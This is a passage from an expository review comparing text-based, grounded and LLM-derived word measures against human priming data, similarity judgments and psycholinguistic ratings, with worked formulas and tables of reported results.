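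Mandera and colleagues also argue that prediction models are a more plausible account of human learning than count models. A count model can compress its table of counts only once the table is complete. Word2vec learns from one example at a time and adjusts its vectors after each wrong prediction, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of how animals learn associations. But the priming results can't establish that people learn this way, because the two methods may produce much the same vectors. Mandera and colleagues cite a mathematical argument that skip-gram implicitly compresses a table of weighted counts.

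In an earlier study, *Predicting semantic priming at the item level* (2008), Hutchison, Balota and colleagues tried to predict the size of the priming effect for 300 word pairs and found no effect of LSA similarity. Mandera and colleagues point out that this analysis also included association strength, which overlaps with LSA similarity and may have hidden its effect.

Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, objected that researchers usually start with pairs already known to produce priming and then check whether a model gives them high similarity scores. That method cannot show whether a high cosine is enough to produce priming. They instead selected pairs by cosine. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into ten bands, assigned 200 German target words evenly to the bands, and drew a prime at random from the words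 that met the requirements for each target.

In their first experiment, with 44 people, Günther and colleagues chose the primes using LSA. LSA similarity did not significantly predict reaction times (p = 0.13), but HAL similarity did (p = 0.004). In the second experiment, with 40 people, they chose the primes using HAL, and both measures were significant predictors. When they combined the data, HAL had the larger effect. Its coefficient was −0.039 on the logarithm of reaction time, so a rise in cosine from 0 to 1 would shorten a 600-millisecond response by about 23 milliseconds, compared with about 17 for LSA.

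Günther and colleagues conclude that HAL is the better predictor. They suggest this is because HAL gives high cosines to words that can replace each other, while LSA gives them to words on the same topics. But the evidence for a difference is modest. The two sets of cosines correlated at 0.91, and in the second experiment the LSA coefficient was slightly larger than HAL's. One effect being significant and another not doesn't mean the two differ significantly. The target also appeared a second after the prime, and two-thirds of the targets were real words. Günther and colleagues accept that people may therefore have used strategies such as guessing related words, but argue that this also requires knowledge of how words are related.

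### Experience, text and categories

A cosine can predict priming without text being the source of the knowledge involved. Cats and dogs appear in similar sentences, but they also look and feel alike and belong to the same category. Fernandino and Conant (2023), in *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing ten models:

- two experiential models built from people's ratings of how much aspects of experience matter to a word's meaning: Exp48, with 48 aspects such as colour and temperature, and Lancaster9, with nine senses and kinds of action;
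- five models trained on text: LSA, HAL, word2vec, GloVe and fastText;
- three taxonomic models, which define similarity by category: one from WordNet and two, with 10 and 21 categories, made for the experiment.

Thirty-one people made lexical decisions about 210 nouns, mixed with 210 invented words, in two sessions about a week apart. Each noun followed a different prime in each session. The prime appeared for 150 milliseconds, followed by a row of hash marks for 50 milliseconds and then the target. The priming effect for a noun was the difference between its standardised reaction times in the two sessions, and a model's prediction was the difference between the noun's similarities to the two primes. Fernandino and Conant call the comparison of predictions and effects RSA, although it uses 210 differences instead of full tables of distances.

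All ten models predicted priming, with Spearman correlations above 0.34 for the effects averaged over people. Because the models' predictions were also correlated with each other, Fernandino and Conant calculated partial correlations, which measure what one predictor explains after another is taken into account:

r(x, y without z) = (rₓᵧ − rₓ₂ × rᵧ₂) / √[(1 − rₓ₂²)(1 − rᵧ₂²)]

where the subscript 2 stands for z. In an invented example, an experiential model correlates with priming at 0.5, a text model at 0.4, and the two models with each other at 0.7. The experiential model's partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.4) / √(0.51 × 0.84) ≈ 0.34. The text model's is (0.4 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √(0.51 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08, so almost everything it predicts is also predicted by the experiential model.

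The real results followed this pattern. Exp48 still predicted priming when the researchers controlled for any of the text or taxonomic models, but none of those models predicted it when the researchers controlled for Exp48. After they controlled for both GloVe and the 21-category model, the partial correlation was 0.176 for Exp48 and 0.127 for Lancaster9, though the Lancaster9 result narrowly missed significance. Every text and taxonomic model fell below 0.09 after they controlled for the best models of the other two kinds. The text models did no better on abstract targets, where one might expect language to matter more, but the 53 abstract words were too few for a firm conclusion.

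Fernandino and Conant conclude that priming depends mainly on similarity of experience, and they found no evidence that distributional information contributes separately. They also considered whether the experiential models had an unfair advantage because people had supplied the ratings. A control model built from 12 other ratings, including musicality and familiarity, predicted priming less well. Properties that people had listed for the words also predicted it less well once the researchers controlled for GloVe or fastText. A model built from human data therefore doesn't always predict priming well. But the 48 aspects may cover more of a word's meaning than the 12 controls, and people who rate them can draw on what they have read and heard as well as what they have seen and touched.

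The choice of words also affects the results. All the words were nouns, and the researchers excluded strongly associated pairs, such as those in which the prime often brings the target to mind. Among the remaining pairs, people's similarity ratings predicted priming after controlling for their association ratings, but association ratings did not predict priming after controlling for similarity. Association may matter more when it is strong. According to Rojewska, a 2000 meta-analysis by Margery Lucas found that the priming effect doubled when related words were also associated.

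Fernandino and Conant chose the primes using similarity scores from HAL and WordNet, two of the sources they were testing. The net effect on these models' results is hard to predict, because the selection removed some related pairs that the models score too low, which would improve their results, but also favoured pairs they score too high, which would worsen them.

The most important limitation is the choice of text models. All five use static vectors, and none was trained mainly on subtitles, which had worked well for Mandera and colleagues. Controlling for GloVe removes only the information that GloVe captures, so a better text model might leave less for Exp48 to explain. Fernandino and Conant acknowledge this possibility. With 210 targets, each correlation also has a margin of error of about 0.14. The experiment is good evidence that ratings of experience capture something these five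 models miss, but much weaker evidence that priming does not depend on information from text.

### Reliability for single word pairs

The priming effect for a single word pair contains a lot of random error, which no model can predict. Heyman, Bruninx and colleagues (2018) report in *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects* that the reliability of these effects in the Semantic Priming Project ranged from only 0.08 to 0.35. Priming appears clearly in averages over many words, but it is uncertain whether *cat* helps people recognise *dog* more than *animal* does.

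Part of the problem comes from subtracting one reaction time from another. If the average times after related and unrelated primes have the same spread and the same reliability r, and correlate with each other at c, the reliability of the difference is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose that r is 0.80 and c is 0.75. The value of c is high because a target that people recognise slowly after one prime is usually recognised slowly after another. The reliability of the priming effect is then only 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. Subtraction removes the stable differences between targets but keeps the errors in both averages. This is one reason Mandera and colleagues predicted reaction times instead of priming effects.

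People also differ in what they know and how they connect words. Heyman and colleagues suggest that *sprouts* may prime *disgusting* for some people and *delicious* for others, and that *titmouse* can't prime *bird* for someone who has never heard of a titmouse. Even one person's response to the same pair can change with a lapse of attention. When the researchers tested 40 people twice, four weeks apart, the priming effects for single pairs were extremely unreliable.

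Larger samples help make measures of priming more reliable. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports data from 25,163 people in 19 languages, the largest collection of priming effects so far. Rojewska gives a reliability of 0.719 for the study's 1,000 English targets.

As with similarity ratings, the ceiling for a model's correlation is the square root of the reliability:

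| Priming effects | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Priming Project | 0.08 to 0.35 | 0.28 to 0.59 |
| Fernandino and Conant | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 19-language project, Polish | 0.524 | 0.72 |
| 19-language project, English | 0.719 | 0.85 |

A correlation of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the least reliable effects in the Semantic Priming Project but poor for the new English data. Exp48 explained 27% of the variance in Fernandino and Conant's averaged effects, about half of the 52% that any model could explain at most.

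### Predicting human priming with newer models

Rojewska used the English and Polish data from the 19-language project to compare fastText vectors, derived from subtitles, with newer models. For fastText and two OpenAI text-embedding models, the measure was the cosine between the two words' vectors. GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM, instead rated each pair from 0 to 100 on how strongly one word brings the other to mind and on how many features they share. Rojewska predicted the size of the priming effect for 935 targets from the difference between each measure's values for the related and unrelated pairs. Word frequency and length alone explained 4.2% of the variance in English and 3.4% in Polish. The table shows how many percentage points each measure added.

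| Added measure | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| fastText cosine | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| text-embedding-3-large cosine | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| text-embedding-3-small cosine | 2.9 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| All three cosines | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini ratings | 0.6 (not significant) | 0.2 (not significant) |

Correcting for unreliability raises fastText's contribution to 10.0 points in English but only 2.6 in Polish, so noisier data don't explain the whole gap. Rojewska suggests that Polish word endings make the vectors less precise, and that some translated pairs may be less closely associated than the English originals.

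FastText's lead over newer models fits an earlier result that Rojewska describes. In 2023, Giovanni Cassani and colleagues found that averaged BERT vectors matched similarity ratings better than word2vec did, but word2vec predicted priming better. However, the 19-language project used the same fastText vectors to choose its related pairs, which may have affected fastText's score. The input format may also matter, since Ranjan found that adding a short prompt before the word raised both OpenAI models' scores on SimLex-999.

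Rojewska thinks that GPT-4o-mini's ratings failed to predict priming because they reflect deliberate judgments, whereas priming is fast and automatic. The ratings were stable when repeated, so random variation in the model's answers does not explain the failure. But in Fernandino and Conant's study, people's deliberate similarity ratings predicted priming about as well as most of the models did. Their raters compared a target's two primes directly, which may have produced finer distinctions than rating each pair separately. GPT-4o-mini's failure may therefore be due more to the rating procedure, or to this particular LLM, than to deliberate judgment in general.

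In other research, *priming* refers to an effect within language models. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, gave seven models a sentence such as *A woman gave the man the book*, followed by the start of another sentence. The models tended to continue with the same grammatical structure, especially when the second sentence mentioned a person from the first. The experiment shows how earlier text affects what a model writes, but it didn't measure human reaction times, so it can't show whether the models predict how people respond.

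Researchers could connect the two kinds of study by measuring how much *cat* raises a model's probability for *dog* and using that increase instead of the cosine to predict how much *cat* speeds up people's responses to *dog*. Unlike a cosine, the increase could depend on which word comes first.

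## Testing whether grounding brings word vectors closer to people

In Fernandino and Conant's priming experiment, vectors made from ratings of experience predicted reaction times better than vectors made from text. Other researchers have tested whether perceptual information also helps predict similarity judgments, and whether that information can come from images instead of ratings.

### The symbol grounding problem

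In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, since each definition would lead only to more unknown characters. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and *Language and embodiment* describes the same circularity in models that link words such as *lemon* only to other words, not to the things they name.

One reply is that language already reflects much of what people perceive. The psychologist Max Louwerse regards language as a shortcut to perceptual knowledge, as Utsumi (2022) explains in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*. People talk about the world they see and touch, so patterns in their sentences partly match patterns in their experience.

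The match has gaps, however. *Sensorimotor distance* (Wingfield and Connell, 2022) cites an earlier finding that patterns of word use separate words for sounds from words for things people see and touch, but don't separate sight from touch. Vocabulary is also coarser than perception. For example, the Japanese word *ashi* can mean either a foot or a leg (De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues, 2021, *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind*).

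Researchers can measure what text vectors miss by adding perceptual information and checking whether the combined vectors predict people's judgments better. An improvement shows that those text vectors lacked something useful, though a better model or more text might also have supplied it. Matching human ratings cannot fully resolve Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because a model could reproduce every rating and still have no connection to the things the words refer to.

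### Three ways to build a grounded model

The simplest grounded vectors consist of human ratings. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, about 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words. They used a scale from 0 to 5 to rate how strongly they experience what each word refers to through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five body parts (head, mouth, hand or arm, foot or leg, and torso). The average ratings give each word a vector of 11 numbers. Other researchers have used lists of properties, but Utsumi notes that these include only what people can put into words, and often only the most distinctive features.

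A second method uses photographs. A network trained to recognise objects turns each photograph of a lemon into a list of numbers, often 2,048 of them. The researcher averages the lists over many photographs and joins the result to the text vector for *lemon*. These vectors still depend on human judgment, because people chose and labelled the categories that the network learned to recognise. In *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* (2023), Carota, Nili and colleagues instead averaged a table of distances from human ratings with one from GloVe, and compared the result with brain activity rather than judgments.

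The third method trains one model on text and images together. According to *Learning grounded word meaning representations on similarity graphs*, early models of this kind were typically only slightly better than text-only models because few words had images. Newer ones, such as ViLBERT, extend BERT and learn from captioned photographs by filling in missing words, identifying hidden parts of the picture and deciding whether a caption belongs to a picture.

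### How the weighting changes the nearest neighbour

To join a text vector to an image vector, a program first scales both to length 1, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger. It then multiplies the text vector by a weight w and the image vector by 1 − w, and writes one after the other. These invented vectors show how much the choice of w can matter:

| | Text vector | Image vector |
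|---|---|---|
| helicopter | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| pilot | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| dragonfly | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In text, *helicopter* is close to *pilot* (a cosine of 0.8) and unrelated to *dragonfly* (0). In the images, it is unrelated to *pilot* (0) and fairly close to *dragonfly* (0.6). With w = 0.5, the joined vectors are (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) for *helicopter*, (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.5) for *pilot* and (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4) for *dragonfly*. The cosine with *helicopter* is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 for *pilot* and 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30 for *dragonfly*, so *pilot* is the nearest neighbour.

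With w = 0.4, the cosines become 0.25 for *pilot* and 0.42 for *dragonfly*, and the order reverses. The general formula shows why such a small change has so large an effect:

joined cosine = (w² × text cosine + (1 − w)² × image cosine) / (w² + (1 − w)²)

Because the formula squares the weights, a w of 0.4 gives the text cosine only 0.16 / 0.52 ≈ 31% of the influence.

### What a fair comparison requires

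If a researcher tries every value of the weight w and reports the best score, the grounded model can never score below the text model, because w = 1 is the text model. The weight should therefore be chosen on different word pairs from those used to compute the score. Several other differences between a grounded model and a text model can also be mistaken for an effect of grounding.

- **The words.** Image collections cover mostly concrete nouns. Both models should be scored on the pairs that have images, since those pairs may be easier or harder than the rest.
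- **The text.** Captions describe what things look like, so a model trained on captioned photographs also reads unusually visual text. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *Measuring Visual Commonsense Knowledge*, found no significant difference in visual knowledge between models trained with images and text models trained on visual text.
- **The vector size.** Joining 2,048 image numbers to 400 text numbers makes a much longer vector, and longer GloVe vectors scored higher on SimLex-999 without any images.
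- **The images themselves.** As a control, the researcher can shuffle the image vectors so that *lemon* gets the photographs of, say, a truck. If the shuffled version improves the score as much as the real one, the improvement has nothing to do with what lemons look like.
- **Concreteness.** A gain on concrete words can hide a loss on abstract ones in an overall score, so each group needs its own.

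### Adding images and emotional ratings

De Deyne and colleagues made the test harder for text models by choosing words from the same category. A model can easily learn from sentences to separate birds from tools, but telling one bird from another may depend more on appearance. Forty people saw 100 sets of three concrete words, such as *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*, and picked the most related pair in each. Another 40 did the same for 100 sets of abstract words, such as *bliss*, *madness* and *paranoia*.

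The text model was word2vec, trained on 2.16 billion words. For concrete words, the researchers joined its vectors to image vectors from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For abstract words, they added nine averaged human ratings of how pleasant a word is, how much emotion it provokes and how much control it suggests. They also tested the models on existing similarity ratings, including those Carina Silberer and Mirella Lapata published for noun pairs in 2014. The table shows Pearson correlations with people's judgments.

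| Judgments | Added information | Text alone | Added information alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of three concrete words | images | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| MEN, 942 pairs | images | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SimLex-999, 300 pairs | images | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Silberer and Lapata, 5,799 pairs | images | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Silberer and Lapata, 1,086 pairs within a category | images | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
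| Sets of three abstract words | emotional ratings | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| SimLex-999, 336 abstract pairs | emotional ratings | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| SimVerb-3500, 1,466 abstract pairs | emotional ratings | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Joining the text and image vectors improved every score. On Silberer and Lapata's pairs, images helped more when both words came from the same category. They helped least on the MEN dataset, even though it is meant for such tests. Many of MEN's pairs contain words from different categories, which a text model can already tell apart.

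The gain for abstract words is more surprising, because people are commonly thought to know such words mainly through language. On the abstract pairs in SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, nine emotional ratings predicted similarity better than a 400-number text vector did. Some of that advantage may come from opposites, which text vectors tend to put too close together. Ratings of pleasantness would separate many of them. Repeating the comparison without opposites would test this explanation.

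De Deyne and colleagues chose the best weight using the same judgments they used for scoring. But tuning one weight on 300 word pairs is unlikely to produce a gain of 0.12 by chance. They didn't match the vector sizes or try shuffled images, so some of the gain from adding images could have another cause. Vector size cannot explain the gain from emotional ratings, which add only nine numbers.

More text reduced the benefit of images but not of emotional ratings. With GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, images raised the correlation for the sets of concrete words by only 0.06, half as much as with word2vec. Emotional ratings still raised the correlation for the abstract sets by 0.17. So some of the visual information that word2vec lacked was available in a larger corpus, though that corpus was far larger than anyone could read.

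Vectors made from word associations gained less from adding images or emotional ratings. Images raised their correlation from 0.76 to 0.81 on the concrete sets, and emotional ratings left it at 0.82 on the abstract ones. This fits the idea that people draw on images and feelings, as well as language, when they say what comes to mind.

### Predicting ratings from ratings

The emotional ratings and the Lancaster norms also came from people, so the comparison is partly circular, as it is with word associations. When people rate how strongly they taste a lemon, they use some of the knowledge they would use to compare *lemon* with *lime*.

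The circularity is only partial because the raters judge single words on specific scales and never compare two words. Words with similar ratings for taste, touch and movement won't necessarily be judged similar to each other. If they are, the result shows which kinds of knowledge help predict similarity judgments, but not how people acquired that knowledge. Someone who has never been near a volcano can still use what they know from films or books to rate how loud one is.

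Wingfield and Connell accept that their measure cannot explain how people get from a word to its meaning, since the raters already knew what the words meant. Ideally, they would measure activity in the sensory and motor areas of the brain while people experience each thing, but this is impossible for tens of thousands of words, so they regard the ratings as a reasonable substitute.

Sensorimotor distance is 1 minus the cosine of two words' Lancaster vectors. It places *alligator* far from *daydream* but close to *monster*, because people mainly see alligators and monsters, hear them to some extent and seldom smell them. But each vector has only 11 numbers, too few to distinguish 39,707 words well. One of the closest pairs in the vocabulary is *hyphen* and *colorfast*, presumably because people experience both almost entirely by sight. The measure also misses relations such as the one between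 *bee* and *honey*.

Wingfield and Connell compared sensorimotor distance with three other measures: cosines from CBOW vectors, distance in WordNet's hierarchy of categories, and overlap between lists of properties that people had written. They used only the word pairs that all four measures covered, which were 181 from WordSim-353, 669 from SimLex-999 and 1,251 from MEN. For each dataset, they looked for the combination of measures that best predicted the human scores.

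| Dataset | Best combination, strongest predictor first | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | CBOW, sensorimotor distance | 53% |
| SimLex-999 | WordNet, sensorimotor distance, property overlap | 34% |
| MEN | CBOW, sensorimotor distance, property overlap, WordNet | 65% |

Every best combination of predictors included sensorimotor distance, but it was never the strongest predictor. Adding it to CBOW alone also improved the predictions. The evidence was weakest on WordSim-353, but even there the human ratings were about 29 times as probable under a model with both measures as under one with only CBOW. CBOW was the best predictor on the two datasets that mostly measure relatedness, but it contributed nothing further on SimLex-999, where WordNet's categories helped most. Which measure appears best therefore depends on the dataset.

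The researchers also compared 264 abstract pairs from SimLex-999, such as *inexpensive* and *cheap*, with 557 concrete pairs, such as *drizzle* and *rain*. Sensorimotor distance predicted similarity about equally well in both groups. A measure based on the senses may work for abstract words because people report sensory experience of many abstract things, and sensations inside the body matter more for abstract words than for concrete ones.

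### Abstract words and the images of related words

Photographs are a less obvious source of information about abstract words. An image search for *love* may return a couple kissing, which leaves out much of what people mean by the word. Utsumi tested whether abstract words could gain visual information indirectly, through concrete words that appear in similar contexts. In the text model, *evening* is close to words such as *dinner*, *candlelight* and *sunset*, so the average of their image vectors can serve as an image vector for *evening*.

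The text vectors came from word2vec, trained on 560 million words, and each image vector came from 20 Flickr photographs. For an abstract word, the indirect method averaged the image vectors of up to ten concrete neighbours. A small neural network then used the vectors to predict how people had rated 533 words on 65 properties, including colour, temperature and pleasantness. Utsumi divided the words into 20 groups by meaning and predicted the ratings for each group after training the network on the other 19. This prevented the network from predicting the ratings for *joy*, for instance, by copying those for a close synonym.

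These are the average correlations between the predicted and actual ratings of a word, when words below the middle of a five-point concreteness scale count as abstract:

| Vectors | 116 abstract words | 417 concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.755 | 0.740 |
| Text and the word's own images | 0.764 | 0.744 |
| Text and, for abstract words, neighbours' images | 0.772 | 0.742 |
| The word's own images only | 0.536 | 0.475 |

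For abstract words, the neighbours' images gave significantly better predictions than text alone or the words' own images, but the gain over text was only 0.017. This gain was larger for words about time, physical actions and social life than for words about emotions or philosophical ideas.

Utsumi concludes that abstract words get some of their meaning from perception through language. The result fits this view but has other possible explanations. The average of ten words' images draws on up to 200 photographs instead of 20, so it contains less noise. It also contains information from text, because Utsumi used the text model to choose the neighbours. Utsumi also set the number of neighbours using the same 533 words, and the competing models had no such adjustment. A useful control would be to average the image vectors of ten randomly chosen concrete words.

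For concrete words, images made no significant difference. Utsumi suspected that the text part of the network had too much capacity compared with the image part, and reduced the text part from 150 units to 30. Images then improved the predictions significantly. This shows that the images contain relevant information, but that the full text vectors already supplied most of it. The result does not necessarily conflict with the gains that De Deyne and colleagues report, because their participants had to compare members of one category. Deciding whether a falcon is more like a flamingo or a penguin is harder than predicting that it has wings.

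### Models trained on text and images together

In *Word Representation Learning in Multimodal Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández (2021) compared BERT with five models that extend it. Four (LXMERT, UNITER, ViLBERT and VisualBERT) started from BERT's weights and were trained on the same captioned photographs with the same tasks, which makes them easy to compare with one another. The fifth, Vokenization, learned to match individual words with images but needs only text after training.

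The researchers collected 113,708 sentences written about photographs and averaged each word's vectors over the sentences that contained it. The four models that take images as input also received the photographs. Every vector had 768 numbers. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings for all word pairs and for pairs in which both words score at least 4 out of 5 for concreteness.

| Model | SimLex-999, all 957 pairs | SimLex-999, 396 concrete | MEN, all 2,976 pairs | MEN, 1,917 concrete |
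|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.519 | 0.486 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| LXMERT | 0.444 | 0.575 | 0.742 | 0.786 |
| UNITER | 0.484 | 0.498 | 0.748 | 0.776 |
| ViLBERT | 0.473 | 0.553 | 0.771 | 0.791 |
| VisualBERT | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.751 | 0.773 |
| Vokenization | 0.488 | 0.505 | 0.807 | 0.815 |

BERT beat all five grounded models, which were trained with images, on the full SimLex-999, but all five beat BERT on the concrete pairs. LXMERT's rank changed the most, from last to first. BERT also came first on the full WordSim-353 and SimVerb-3500, while all five grounded models beat it on MEN, where most words are concrete.

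Individual word pairs suggest how images can help or hurt. People rate *creator* and *maker* as very similar, and so does BERT, but ViLBERT and Vokenization do not. In the sentences about photographs, *creator* usually refers to a person and *maker* to a machine. People consider *bakery* and *zebra* unrelated, and the two grounded models correctly gave them lower similarities than BERT did.

This comparison controls for vector size and separates concrete words from the rest, but it doesn't control for the text used in training. The four models that started from BERT were also trained on many captions that BERT had not been trained on. Hagström and Johansson's result suggests that the captions alone could account for some of these models' advantage on concrete words. A BERT model trained further on the same captions, without the photographs, would be a better baseline. Pezzelle and colleagues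 also picked each model's best layer using the benchmark itself, which slightly favours models with more layers. BERT had 13 and LXMERT only 5, so this doesn't explain LXMERT's lead.

More recent comparisons show no general advantage for models trained with images. Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 language models with object names and found that image training brought no improvement. *Aligned Machine*, which tests embedding models against people's comparative judgments, finds that training on several kinds of data helps more on some tasks than on others. According to *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), Bavaresco and Fernández found in 2025 that text-only vectors can capture information about experience better than vectors from models trained with images.

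In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the text-only versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 agreed more closely with people's ratings than the versions that also accept images. The text-only model scored 0.703 against 0.517 at 8 billion parameters, and 0.507 against 0.457 at 4 billion. The versions may also differ in their training data and later tuning, so the images did not necessarily cause the difference.

Whether images help may depend on how well a model already represents meaning. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) compares a model trained on recorded speech with a version that also learned from images. Speech models mainly group words that sound alike. Grounding did not correct this, and it made groups of words from the same semantic category less distinct. But in text models, grounding made such groups more distinct. The study concludes that current methods make semantic categories more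 distinct only in models that already represent meaning well.

*Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) avoids several of these problems. It uses images to set the starting values of some word vectors in a small language model, then trains the model on text alone. The architecture and task are the same as an ordinary text model's. Each test item is labeled with how often the word appeared in the training text and whether its vector started from images. Researchers can therefore compare equally common words with and without visual information.

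## Asking large language models to rate words

Norms such as the Lancaster ratings take thousands of people to produce, and many languages have few such norms. Having ten people rate each of 100,000 words would take about 1,000 hours of work, at roughly 1,000 ratings an hour. An LLM can rate the same words in a few hours at very low cost. Whether researchers can use its ratings depends on how they ask for them and what they need them for.

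### Collecting the ratings

Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend the following procedure.

1. Start from the instructions that human raters received. Explain the ends of the scale, with example words if they help, and ask for a number only. One prompt for concreteness gives *hope* as an example of a 1 and *blackbird* as an example of a 5.
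2. Send each word in a separate query through a programming interface. In a chat window, earlier words and answers can affect the next rating.
3. Fix the temperature, usually at 0, and report it along with the prompt and the model. Even at 0, commercial models can give slightly different answers on different runs.
4. If the model reveals how probable each answer was, take the weighted mean of the possible answers.
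5. If the words have to go in a list, run the list in two different orders and correlate the results. A correlation below about 0.96 suggests that the words are affecting each other's ratings.
6. Check the ratings against human ones before using them.

For the fourth step, suppose that a model rates the familiarity of *zucchini* from 1 to 5 and gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.12, 4 a probability of 0.45 and 5 a probability of 0.43. The weighted mean is

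0.12 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.43 × 5 = 4.31

The most likely answer is 4. A less familiar word with probabilities of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.12 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5 would also get a 4, but its weighted mean is 3.69, so the method separates words that would otherwise tie. Asking for decimals is less reliable because models often answer in whole numbers.

As the last step, the guide recommends collecting human ratings for about 1,000 words. Ten to fifteen raters per word are usually enough, which amounts to 10 to 15 hours of rating. Model ratings that correlate below 0.7 with human ratings are of little use as a replacement. The researchers obtained concreteness estimates for German words that correlated above 0.85 with several human datasets, and they see little point in asking people to rate the remaining million or more German words.

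### Familiarity ratings before and after fine-tuning

In a detailed case study in the preprint of the guide, Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, how familiar 2,545 English words are. People had already rated these words for the MRC database of 1981 and the Glasgow norms of 2019, and the two sets of human ratings correlated at 0.80. The model's best configurations produced ratings that correlated at 0.79 with the MRC ratings and 0.82 with the Glasgow norms.

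Small changes to the prompt and scoring affected the correlation. Using weighted means raised it by up to 0.10, while running the word into the sentence without a colon and quotation marks lowered it by 0.12. The best prompt included three example words with their ratings. For Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download, weighted means raised the correlation by about 0.30, but it was still 0.20 lower than GPT-4o-mini's with the same prompt.

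The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on human ratings of 1,500 of the words. On the other 1,045 words, its correlation with human ratings rose to about 0.9. This is higher than the correlation of 0.80 between the two human datasets, but about equal to the ceiling that this correlation implies, √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

Some of the gain came from learning the habits of a particular group of raters. Training on the Glasgow ratings raised the correlation with Glasgow by 0.10, but training on the MRC ratings raised it by only 0.03. A fine-tuned model can also reproduce the limits of its training data. In a Spanish study that the preprint describes, raters put every word learned after age 11 into one category, and the fine-tuned model gave all late-learned words an age of 10 or 11.

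Fine-tuning can also succeed where asking fails. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs how memorable words are and found essentially no correlation between the answers and people's performance in a memory test. After the models were fine-tuned on 527 words, their estimates explained 53% to 59% of the variance for the remaining words. People are also poor judges of what they will remember (for sentences, their opinions correlate with actual memorability at only 0.24), so an LLM that reproduced human opinion perfectly would still do badly on this task.

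### Scores from GPT-4 to newer models

The first broad test of prompted ratings was Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* It gave GPT-4 nearly the same instructions as the human raters, with a temperature of 0 and one item per query. These are some of the Spearman correlations with the published averages:

| Judgment | Correlation |
|---|---|
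| Similarity, SimLex-999 | 0.86 |
| Relatedness of one word's uses in two sentences | 0.82 |
| Similarity, SimVerb-3500 | 0.81 |
| Concreteness of ambiguous words | 0.81 |
| Iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in *slurp*) | 0.59 |
| Dominance (how much control a word suggests) | 0.39 |

The SimLex-999 score exceeds those of all the vectors described so far and the leave-one-out agreement of 0.78. GPT-4 still made the familiar mistake of rating opposites as too similar, scoring those in SimVerb-3500 an average of 2.53 points higher than people did. It also overestimated how related two meanings of one word are, such as "toast" in *toast the strudel* and *toast the host*.

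Trott then checked whether using GPT-4's ratings instead of people's would change a study's conclusions. An earlier study had predicted people's iconicity ratings from eight properties, such as word frequency. When Trott used GPT-4's iconicity ratings instead, all eight effects kept the same direction, though three changed significantly in size. Correlations between different ratings were less consistent between the human and GPT-4 data. In the human norms, more pleasant words tended to be more exciting (r = 0.31), but in GPT-4's ratings they tended to be slightly less exciting (r = −0.16), so a study of this relationship would have reached the opposite conclusion.

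Later scores are often higher. In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) asked three GPT models and Gemini 2.0 to rate 390 words on 11 properties, and averaged ten ratings per word. For the more advanced models, about half of the correlations with people's ratings were above 0.9. The weakest correlations were for arousal (how exciting a word is), dominance and humour, which people rated less consistently.

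One of the three GPT models was GPT-4, and it also did better than in Trott's study, so newer models don't fully explain the rise. Kello and colleagues presented words in lists of 78, which the guide warns against, and reshuffled the words for each of the ten runs. They suspect that averaging over different lists helped. Setting the temperature to 0 hardly changed their correlations. But Trott's words for these properties were all ambiguous, which probably made them harder to rate, so the comparison doesn't show that lists are better than separate queries. Showing that would require ratings of the same words collected both ways.

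Models that anyone can download have scored lower. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) tested ten of them on 14 properties and over 100,000 words. Each model's average correlation with people's ratings was between 0.48 and 0.67. These scores are lower partly because the test was harder, with five sensory ratings and many more words. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

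### Correct order, wrong numbers

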